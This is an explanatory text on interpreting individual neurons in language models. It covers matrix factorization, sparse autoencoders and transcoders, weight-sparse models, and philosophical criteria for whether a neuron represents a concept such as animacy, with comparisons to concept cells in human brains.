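Instead of choosing neurons for a known task, a researcher can look for groups that tend to fire together. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, record a layer's activations in a table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximate it as a product of two smaller tables:

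A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a group of weighted neurons, and Y gives the strength of each group at each token. Strengths can't be negative, so groups can only be added together, but a neuron's weight within a group can be negative. The method sets all but the largest weights in each group to zero.

For example, suppose one neuron fires for people and animals, a second only for people and a third only for animals. Z could contain a "person" group with weights (2, 1, 0) on the three neurons and an "animal" group with weights (2, 0, 1). If "nurse" has a strength of 1.5 for the first group and 0 for the second, the neurons' activations are 3, 1.5 and 0. The first neuron belongs to both groups, as expected of a neuron for animacy in general.

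Shafran and colleagues found this kind of structure for days of the week. The groups for all seven days shared a core of neurons, and each group also had neurons of its own. They amplified these sets separately in GPT-2 Large after the words "I think that". The core neurons raised the scores of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. The neurons exclusive to Thursday raised its score by 4.5 and lowered the scores of most other days, but those exclusive to Tuesday raised its score by only 0.5.

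To compare methods, they amplified or reversed each group while Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 2B continued a text, and had GPT-4o-mini rate how well the text expressed the intended concept and how fluent it was. The groups scored higher than sparse autoencoder directions in every layer tested. The groups also often matched or exceeded directions calculated from labelled examples by subtracting the average for neutral sentences from the average for sentences about the concept. These steering scores are somewhat inflated for every method, because each direction was scored on its best result from 14 combinations of strength and sign. At detecting concepts, the groups were about as good as the public autoencoders.

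The method takes little compute and keeps a direct link to the model's neurons. But Shafran and colleagues tested fewer than 500 groups per layer, compared with thousands or millions of directions in an autoencoder. They also note that different random starting values may produce different groups. A common property like animacy is more likely to have its own group than a rare one.

### Recovering neurons that are already known

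In an ordinary model, nobody knows the correct directions, so it is hard to tell whether an autoencoder or transcoder has found them. The Sparse Transformer described earlier provides a test, because its specialized neurons are already known. Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on its middle layer, giving each the same number of units as the layer has neurons, with the same number active at a time. For each real neuron, they found the learned direction closest to its output vector v_i, then averaged over all N neurons:

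(1/N) Σ_i max_j cos(v_i, d_j)

The average cosine was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. Random directions would score about 0.23, because at least one of 8,192 is usually somewhat close. A cosine of 0.709 means the learned direction accounts for half of the neuron vector's squared length, while 0.465 means about a fifth. The transcoder also scored higher when Korznikov and colleagues changed the number of active units or used two other kinds of sparsity.

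The autoencoder's low score is surprising because it reproduced the layer's output with a normalized squared error of only about 0.04. It could evidently reconstruct the output almost correctly from the wrong directions, so a low reconstruction error is poor evidence that the model uses the directions the autoencoder learned. The transcoder has to predict the layer's output from its input, which probably rules out some of these wrong directions.

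Even the transcoder recovered the neurons' input vectors less well, with an average cosine of 0.564. This figure is more relevant to selectivity, since the input vector determines what makes a neuron fire. The test was also unusually easy, because the researchers knew how many neurons there were and how many were active.

### Objections to learned directions

One objection to learned directions is that random ones do almost as well on common tests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions that kept part of the network frozen at random values. When a classifier could use five units, the frozen versions scored only 3 to 8 percent lower. Another version, whose directions could move only slightly from their random starting points, reconstructed the activations about as well as a fully trained autoencoder. Among thousands of directions,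 an "animals" direction may therefore classify well by chance. The recovery test partly counters this objection, because both methods scored well above the level expected of random directions.

Directions can also split into several or absorb one another. In Templeton and colleagues' smallest autoencoder, which had about 1 million directions, one direction represented San Francisco. It split into two in the 4-million-direction autoencoder and into eleven in the 34-million-direction one. Similarly, a direction for animals might split into ones for pets, birds and livestock, none of which would have high recall for animals.

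Absorption causes a general direction, such as one for "animal", to miss some of the examples it should cover. Suppose the representation of "dog" consists of an "animal" part and a perpendicular "dog" part, each of length 1. Using two directions gives a total length of 2, while a single direction that combines both parts gives only 1.41. The penalty on total length therefore favors a "dog" direction that already includes "animal". The "animal" direction then doesn't activate on "dog" but still activates on less common animals, and a researcher who saw only its top examples might never notice the gap.

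Shafran and colleagues reply that splitting may reflect how models build specific concepts, not only how autoencoders are trained. Their weekday neurons fit this view, because the general concept and the individual days both corresponded to sets of neurons with different effects. This doesn't solve the problem of absorption, since a direction that misses some examples of its concept would still give misleading results on a contrast set.

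The size of the autoencoder also determines which concepts it represents. Templeton and colleagues looked for directions that represented individual animals, foods, cities and chemical elements. A concept had about an even chance of having its own direction if its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of directions in use. Their largest autoencoder used about 12 million of its 34 million directions, so a word that occurred much less than once in 12 million tokens probably had no direction of its own. They found directions for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. They argue that a missing direction doesn't imply missing information, because several broader directions can together identify a specific concept.

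Some learned directions closely match single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, searched 13 public transcoders for units whose input and output vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a single neuron. These units made up a substantial fraction of the active ones in late layers. The other units varied more between training runs and stayed closer to their random starting values, so they may depend more on the transcoder than on the model.

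Templeton and colleagues found no similar neuron for 82 percent of directions in Claude 3 Sonnet, which seems to contradict this result. But they studied the residual stream halfway through the model, where the outputs of many layers are added together, while a transcoder imitates a single layer. Together, the results suggest that single neurons are most likely to be adequate in late layers, so a single animate-subject neuron in a middle layer may be less adequate.

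### Models trained to be sparse

Training a sparse model avoids having to extract directions afterwards. Korznikov and colleagues looked for small circuits in the Sparse Transformer using 16 prompts with a highly predictable next word. They added neurons to the circuit one at a time, set all others to zero, and stopped when the word had at least 95 percent of its original probability. Zeroing is less of a problem here than in other models because nearly all of the Sparse Transformer's neurons are normally at zero. For 15 of the 16 prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough, with a median of 12.

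They also removed each circuit from the full model, which gave much more varied results:

| Next word | Neurons in the circuit | Probability left after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| "mirror" | 3 | 91% |
| "better" | 10 | 4% |
| "chase" | 13 | 47% |
| "prince" | 14 | 14% |
| "door" | 49 | 2% |

Three neurons are enough to predict "mirror", but the model can predict it almost as well without them, presumably because other neurons can produce the same prediction. A small circuit may therefore be only one of several sufficient explanations of a prediction.

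Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that because the model is small and was trained only on children's stories, its neurons mostly represent surface patterns, characters' states and story conventions, and it lacks abstract reasoning and world knowledge. The prompts are also close to stock phrases, such as "She brushed her hair and looked in the", so the circuits may contain no general knowledge of subjects or verbs. The sparse model also needed eight times as many MLP neurons as a dense model that predicted text equally well.

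Sparsity can apply to the weights instead of the activations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a model's weights to zero during training, so that each neuron has few connections. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar prediction loss, and removing them severely reduced performance. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many individual nonzero weights also have a recognizable function, far more than in a dense model.

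A neuron found in a sparse model may not exist in the dense model that a researcher wants to understand. Gao and colleagues partly solve this with bridges, which are linear maps that translate between the activations of an existing dense model and those of a sparse one. They train the bridges so that a mixture of layers from both models still predicts text well. In principle, a researcher could find an animate-subject neuron in the sparse model and use a bridge to test the corresponding direction in the dense one.

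### Deciding what to do about the months

For the animate-subject neuron that also fires on months, the easiest option is to combine it with other neurons. Suppose average precision on ordinary text rises from 0.45 with the best neuron to 0.85 with three neurons and 0.88 with fifty. Three neurons are then the better choice, because a person can describe and test each of them, and the other 47 add little. If fifty neurons reach only 0.55, the information is probably spread across many more neurons or missing from that layer, and a transcoder is worth the extra effort.

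A transcoder direction is more convincing if it also appears in a second training run and in a transcoder of a different size. If its input and output vectors closely match those of one neuron, the researcher can use that neuron instead. Otherwise, the researcher needs to test the direction separately on common and rare animals, since absorption would stop it from responding to some common words like "dog".

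The purest option won't necessarily have the largest effect on the model. To compare effects fairly, the researcher should change the layer's output by the same amount each time. If removing three neurons changes the output by a vector of length 2 and removing a learned direction changes it by a vector of length 6, the direction may have a larger effect on the prediction after "The boy opened" just because the change is larger. Scaling both changes to length 2 removes this advantage. The test should also include sentences about months, where removing a good animate-subject unit should have almost no effect.

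## Whether a selective neuron represents a concept

Machine learning researchers often call any activation inside a network a representation. In that sense, saying that a neuron represents animacy adds nothing to the finding that it responds to animate subjects. Philosophers of cognitive science set stricter conditions for representation, and researchers can test some of them on a language model. As before, neurons and numbers without a named source are invented.

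### From correlation to representation

A neuron's activation correlates with animacy if it tends to be higher for animate subjects. Information is a broader relation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines it as mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after learning Y. If half of the subjects in a test set are animate, the uncertainty about animacy is 1 bit. If a neuron fires on 90 percent of the animate subjects and 10 percent of the others, knowing whether it fired reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the neuron carries 0.53 bits of information about animacy.

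A neuron can also carry information about animacy without correlating with it. Suppose a gated neuron has an activation of 5 on people, −5 on animals and 0 on objects. If people and animals are equally common, the average activation is 0 for both animate subjects and objects, so the correlation is zero. But the neuron still carries full information about animacy, because its activation is nonzero only when the subject is animate and zero only when it is an object.

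*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that smoke carries information about fire even if no system interprets the smoke. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink at the factory that printed it. People who navigate with the map use only the information about streets, so it represents the streets but not the ink. An animate-subject neuron likewise carries information about everything that tends to accompany animate subjects, such as plural nouns and early positions in the sentence.

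The philosopher Fred Dretske gave an influential account of what else representation requires. In *Knowledge and the flow of information*, Dretske (1983) used the mathematical theory of information to work out what information a signal carries about its source. Information in this sense is always true, as *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) notes, but a representation can be false, so Dretske added the idea of a function. Feser (2010) gives the example of a faulty doorbell that rings by itself. People still take the ringing to mean that someone has pressed the button, because the doorbell's function is to indicate that.

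People give doorbells their function, but a neuron would have to get one another way. In Stich's summary of Dretske, an internal state can acquire a function through learning. The state comes to cause a movement because it indicates some condition, and indicating that condition becomes its function. Training might do something similar for a neuron. If a neuron already tends to fire on animate subjects, and "wanted" often follows them, training will strengthen the part of the neuron's output vector that promotes "wanted". The neuron then promotes "wanted" because it indicates animacy. This account is controversial. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails.

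### Harding's three criteria

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns these ideas into three criteria for language models, with a test for each. The last two columns show how the tests apply to the running examples.

| Criterion | Test | Animate-subject neuron | State-change neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A classifier can read the property from activations on new inputs | It separates "the nurse fell" from "the vase fell" | It separates "the ice melted" from "the dog barked" |
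| Use | Removing the information makes the output worse in the expected way | After "The boy opened", an object becomes less likely | After "Kim broke", a full stop becomes more likely |
| Misrepresentation | Correcting a wrong activation makes the output better in the expected way | The model stops treating a car called a jaguar as an animal | The model stops treating broken news as a damaged object |

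The words "in the expected way" matter because almost any damage to a network can make its output worse. Harding gives the example of a model that assigns 99 percent probability to "is" and 1 percent to "are" after "the man with the children". If removing information about number makes the two verbs equally likely, the model was using that information. If the model instead assigns 99 percent to "was" and 1 percent to "were", it still distinguishes singular from plural, so the change is not evidence that it was using information about number.

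A neuron can meet the first criterion without meeting the second. For example, removing the GPT-2 neuron that Balogh compared to a vote counter barely affected predictions.

To test the third criterion, the researcher needs a sentence that the model gets wrong. Suppose the text is "The jaguar had a flat tyre. The jaguar", and the neuron has an activation of 4.0 at the final word. The model gives "growled" a probability of 6 percent and "stopped" 2 percent. The researcher lowers the activation to 0.4, its usual value for objects. If "growled" drops to 1 percent and "stopped" rises to 5 percent, the neuron had misrepresented the car as an animal. But if "growled" was never likely, the model has made no error, and the activation of 4.0 may mean only that the neuron responds to the word "jaguar".

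The same reasoning applies when the state-change neuron fires on "During dinner the news broke". If the model then predicts "into", as though the news had shattered, and lowering the neuron's activation corrects the prediction, the neuron had misrepresented the event. If the model's prediction was already sensible, "state change" is probably the wrong description of the neuron.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the criteria of information, use and misrepresentation to a small network whose task depends on whether inputs match. Part of the network treats two different inputs as the same, and the network then gives the wrong answer. The paper concludes that this part misrepresents the inputs, which may help explain the error.

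Harding also requires that the intervention leave information about other properties roughly unchanged. This is difficult with a single neuron because it has only one activation. Lowering that activation removes information about animacy and about anything else it indicates, such as agency. Harding suggests two controls already described as partial remedies: sentences where the property is irrelevant, and inputs that separate correlated properties.

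### Whether a representation has to be capable of error

Yetman shares Harding's requirement for information but drops the one for misrepresentation. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables reliable behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour. Yetman doesn't claim that these conditions are necessary.

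Yetman argues for dropping the requirement using the example of a map that is correct about Toronto's highways and wrong about everything else. A driver who stays on the highways does as well with this map as with a perfect one, so an inaccurate representation can lead to success. This is a good objection to defining representation by success, but it is less damaging to Harding, who requires only that error be possible, because the map misrepresents the side streets.

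Harding asks whether a model represents a property for a particular task, whereas Yetman wants a representation to help explain behaviour wherever the property matters. Suppose the animate-subject neuron makes "wanted" more likely after "the dog" but doesn't affect the choice between "who" and "which", or between "she" and "it". It could pass Harding's tests for the task of predicting verbs, but the case that it represents animacy would be weaker on Yetman's account.

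The neuron that also fires on the names of months raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the problem with a mental state that either a dog or a blow to the head can cause. A causal theory has to explain why the state means "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head". Similarly, firing on "October" is an error if the neuron represents animate subjects, but not if it represents "animate subject or month".

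Harding's intervention helps decide between these descriptions. The researcher can lower the activation on "October" to its usual value for objects:

- If predictions improve, firing on "October" was an error about animacy.
- If they get worse, the model uses the firing for months too, and the description should include them.
- If they don't change, other neurons may already tell the later layers that this is a month.

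### Rival descriptions of the same activations

A neuron that fires on "The nurse chased" but not on "The vase fell" might respond to animate subjects, agents, people, or something else that differs between the two sentences. It might also fire because a verb of wanting, such as "hopes", is likely to come next, although this is less likely because "The nurse chased" already has a verb. The table shows how each kind of neuron should respond at the last word.

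| Text | Animate subject | Agent | Person as subject | Verb of wanting next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse chased | fires | fires | fires | silent |
| The dog chased | fires | fires | silent | silent |
| The dog was chased | fires | silent | silent | silent |
| The storm destroyed | silent | fires weakly | silent | silent |
| The company still | silent | unclear | silent | fires |

The storm should produce a weak response in the agent neuron because it causes a change but has no intentions. The company's role is unclear because the sentence could continue with "wants" or "exists". Any two columns differ in at least one row where the prediction is clear, so these five texts are enough in principle to tell the descriptions apart.

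Existing tests of animacy often don't separate people from animals. *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models* (Ranaldi, Pucci and Zanzotto, 2024) includes two examples from BLiMP in which "woman" is acceptable but an animal is not: "The glove was noticed by some mouse" and "Galileo is concealed by the horse." Mice and horses are animate, so a neuron that distinguished these sentences from the acceptable ones would be responding to people.

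Some philosophers determine what a signal represents by looking at its effects. *Teleosemantics* (a chapter on theories that base meaning on biological function) gives the example of monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up at an eagle alarm and look down at a snake alarm. On this view, each call represents the circumstance in which the listeners' response would be appropriate.

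For a neuron, the later layers take the place of the listeners. If the neuron only makes "hoped" and "refused" more likely, it represents something like "subject with wishes", a category that includes companies. If it also makes "slept" and "died" more likely, "animate subject" is a better description. This approach can conflict with a description based on inputs. A neuron that fires on worms and makes "hoped" more likely would, on this view, misrepresent worms as having wishes, even if its activations separated animate from inanimate subjects perfectly.

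The state-change neuron's activity could also have other explanations. The neuron could be responding to damage, and "The vase broke" and "the window cracked" can't rule this out because both describe damage. "The wound healed" is a better test because it describes a change for the better. The neuron could also fire because a direct object is likely to come next, in which case it should be active on "The boy kicked" but not on "After the crash the vase broke".

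### A peanut in love

In 2023, *When Language Models Fall in Love* used stories in which objects come to life to test ten models of that time, from the GPT-2, OPT and first LLaMA families. It compared them with people, whose brains produce a stronger electrical response, called the N400, to a word that doesn't fit its context. For the models, it measured surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ p

Here p is the probability that the model gives the word. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits.

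The first experiment used 60 stories from an earlier Dutch study, translated into English. In one, a nurse talks to either a sailor or an oar that has been in a boating accident. In the Dutch study, people's N400 was high at the first mention of an object like the oar, but by the third mention it was no higher than for the sailor. The models' surprisal also fell sharply, but at the third mention it was still significantly higher for the object than for the person in all but the largest. By the fifth mention, the difference had disappeared in more of the large models.

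This could be repetition, since transformers are good at copying words that have already appeared. A second experiment avoided the problem by measuring how strongly the models predicted an adjective at the end of the story. For example, a story about a diamond that likes to sing ends by calling the diamond either "foolish" or "valuable". On average, every model predicted adjectives like "foolish" more strongly, and the large models did so in more than 90 percent of stories. Without the story, the models predicted adjectives like "valuable" more strongly.

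The third experiment used 120 stories in which, for example, a peanut or a fellow smiles and is then amazed at winning two million dollars. From the first of these words ("smiles") to the second ("amazed"), surprisal fell only slightly for the objects and stayed level or rose for the people. The gap between objects and people was smaller in larger models but remained significant, so the models had adapted only partly to objects that act like people.

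Even the second and third experiments don't establish that a model treats the diamond or the peanut as alive. It could be responding only to the tone of the story, and Michaelov and colleagues built a simple model in 2023 that does this. The paper therefore also includes a test on 10,000 sentences with a single clue, such as "The chair spoke and began to". These were built from 181 nouns for objects and 191 verbs that imply a living subject.

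The researchers compared each model's next-word predictions for each sentence with its predictions after "The chair began to" and after a sentence about a person. Adding the verb made the predictions more like those for a person in every model. In the OPT models, and slightly in the LLaMA models, the predictions were closer to those for a person than to those for the object without the verb. Psychological verbs had a somewhat stronger effect than physical ones. Results varied widely between sentences. After "The kilt commented and started to", the most likely words included "walk" and "laugh", but after "The telephone sighed and began to", the most likely word was "ring".

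Ranaldi and colleagues repeated the story experiments with newer models, including GPT-4 and versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. Their results for repeated mentions followed the same pattern, and only the largest models matched people's adaptation at the third mention. They couldn't obtain word probabilities from every model, so they asked the models to rate their surprise from 0 to 30. This is weaker evidence because a model can base its rating on what it has learned about surprising stories, regardless of the probabilities it would have given the words.

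Neither study examined neurons. Punzo and colleagues have since traced how models predict people and things through whole layers, but not for objects that come to life. The following texts would test an individual neuron at the last word:

| Text | Usual animacy of the noun | Animacy in the story | Human-like character | Verb of wanting next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fellow smiled. Then the fellow | fires | fires | fires | fires |
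| A dog barked. Then the dog | fires | fires | silent | fires |
| A peanut smiled. Then the peanut | silent | fires | fires | fires |
| A peanut rolled. Then the peanut | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| A peanut smiled. Then the peanut hit | silent | fires | fires | silent |

The last column is based on the assumption that the model predicts the smiling peanut will want something. The final row separates a neuron that tracks the peanut's animacy from one that tracks the next verb, because "hit" takes an object. Another useful test is "A girl smiled. Then the peanut", since a neuron that fires there may be responding to the earlier "smiled" and not to a living peanut.

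A neuron's silence on the sighing telephone is harder to interpret if the model still predicts "ring". The neuron could track animacy in context, because the model may not have treated the telephone as alive. Harding's third test can help, in which the researcher raises the neuron's activation to its usual value for people. If "cry" then becomes more likely than "ring", the neuron had misrepresented the telephone as an ordinary object.

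### Concept cells and localist coding

Neuroscientists have long argued about whether single cells stand for concepts. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from people with epilepsy who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. One cell responded to different photographs of the actor Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name, so it couldn't have been responding only to a visual pattern. Researchers later called such neurons concept cells.

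In 2009, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that findings like these support localist coding, in which a single neuron stands for one thing and its activity can be interpreted without looking at other neurons. A localist neuron doesn't have to be perfectly selective. It may respond weakly to similar things, just as a neuron for one word might respond a little to another word with nearly the same spelling.

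Two replies appeared the following year. Plaut and McClelland argued that networks with distributed coding, where a pattern across many neurons represents each thing, can also contain highly selective neurons. Quian Quiroga and Kreiman objected that experimenters can show a patient only a tiny fraction of the things the patient knows. Suppose someone knows 20,000 people and objects, and a neuron responds to 50 of them. If the neuron responds to one picture in a set of 100, there is a 78 percent chance that it will respond to none of the other 99. It would look like a cell for one person even though it responds to 49 other things.

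Language models largely remove this practical problem, because a researcher can record a neuron's activation on millions of passages, but the disagreement about distributed coding remains. Bowers and colleagues also argued in 2014 that networks learn selective units when they have to keep several things active at once, because overlapping patterns become ambiguous when added together. The earlier example in which an animate subject and a state change together looked like a month has this same ambiguity.

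### Human neurons that respond to word meanings

In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024) recorded 287 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of 13 people who were awake during brain surgery. The participants listened to an average of 131 sentences each. The researchers sorted the words into nine groups by meaning, including actions, food, animals, names, and people and family. They found that 48 of the neurons, or 17 percent, responded differently to at least one group than to all the other words.

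Their statistical correction covered the nine groups but apparently not the number of neurons, so about 14 of the 287 would pass by chance. The 48 that passed are still well above that number, but they were only moderately selective. On a scale where 0 means equal responses to all groups and 1 means a response to only one, the averages were 0.32 and 0.42 for the two types of electrode. A "food neuron" in this study therefore distinguishes food words from other words on average, but may also respond to many of those other words.

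The choice of groups also affected what the study could find. People, names and animals were separate groups, so a neuron that responded to all animate things would count as responding to three groups and look less selective than one that responded only to animals. Of the 19 selective neurons recorded with the first type of electrode, 16 responded to one group and three responded to two. This pattern may reflect how the brain divides meanings, but the analysis didn't test animacy as a single group.

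Two controls suggest that the neurons didn't just respond to the sounds of words. Their activity differed more between words that sound the same, like "sun" and "son", than between words with related meanings, like "son" and "dad". When the participants heard the same words in random order, average selectivity fell from 0.34 to 0.19 with one type of electrode and from 0.39 to 0.29 with the other. "Sun" and "son" are spelled differently, so a language model receives them as different tokens. The first result therefore may not contradict Ait Hou and Hwa, who found that sharing a word made activations in language models more similar than sharing a meaning did. A closer comparison would use words like "bank", whose two senses have the same spelling and sound.

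Jamali and colleagues also tried to identify a word's group from the combined activity of the selective neurons. With all 48 neurons, they were right 36 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Accuracy was 31 percent for the first type of electrode, and it was similar when they drew neurons at random from the whole population. Other neurons may therefore also carry useful information about meaning.

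Accuracy was 26 percent for the most predictable tenth of words but only 10 percent, no better than chance, for the least predictable tenth. Some of the activity may therefore reflect what the listener expected from the sentence, much as a neuron in a language model may reflect the next word. The study only recorded activity, so it provides evidence for Harding's first criterion but can't test whether the brain uses these neurons to understand the words.

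### Three views of the same neuron

The animate-subject neuron that also fires on months is a useful test of the main positions in this debate. Suppose half of its firings in news reports are on animate subjects and half on months. Patching it alone recovers 15 percent of the difference between "The boy opened" and "The door opened". Patching it with two other neurons recovers 60 percent, and the three together distinguish animate subjects from months.

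Even someone who holds that single neurons can stand for concepts would have to accept that this one doesn't stand for animate subjects in news reports, because its activation alone isn't enough to tell whether the subject is alive. They could still be right about other neurons, since their view requires only that some neurons can be interpreted individually. The Gemma neuron that is positive after plural subjects and negative after singular ones is a reasonable candidate. The weakness of this view is that a neuron can look like a good example until someone tests it on the right kind of text.

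The view that only populations represent concepts fits this case better, since the three neurons together do what none of them does alone. But a classifier given enough neurons can detect almost any property, including many that the model never uses. A claim about a population therefore needs evidence that the model uses what the classifier detects, just as a claim about a single neuron needs evidence of use. Such evidence would support the claim about these three neurons, but it wouldn't show that every concept needs a population.

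A third view is that the answer depends on what the description is for. Someone who wants to find animate subjects in fairy tales, where months are rare, could use the single neuron and call it an animacy detector, but someone who wants to know why a model makes mistakes about "October" could not. Harding accepts a version of this view, in which the amount of evidence needed to call something a representation depends on what the researcher wants to explain. But the researcher's purpose doesn't change how the neuron responds to "October" or what happens when its activation is set to zero. A description that gets those facts wrong will mislead anyone who relies on it for text that contains months.
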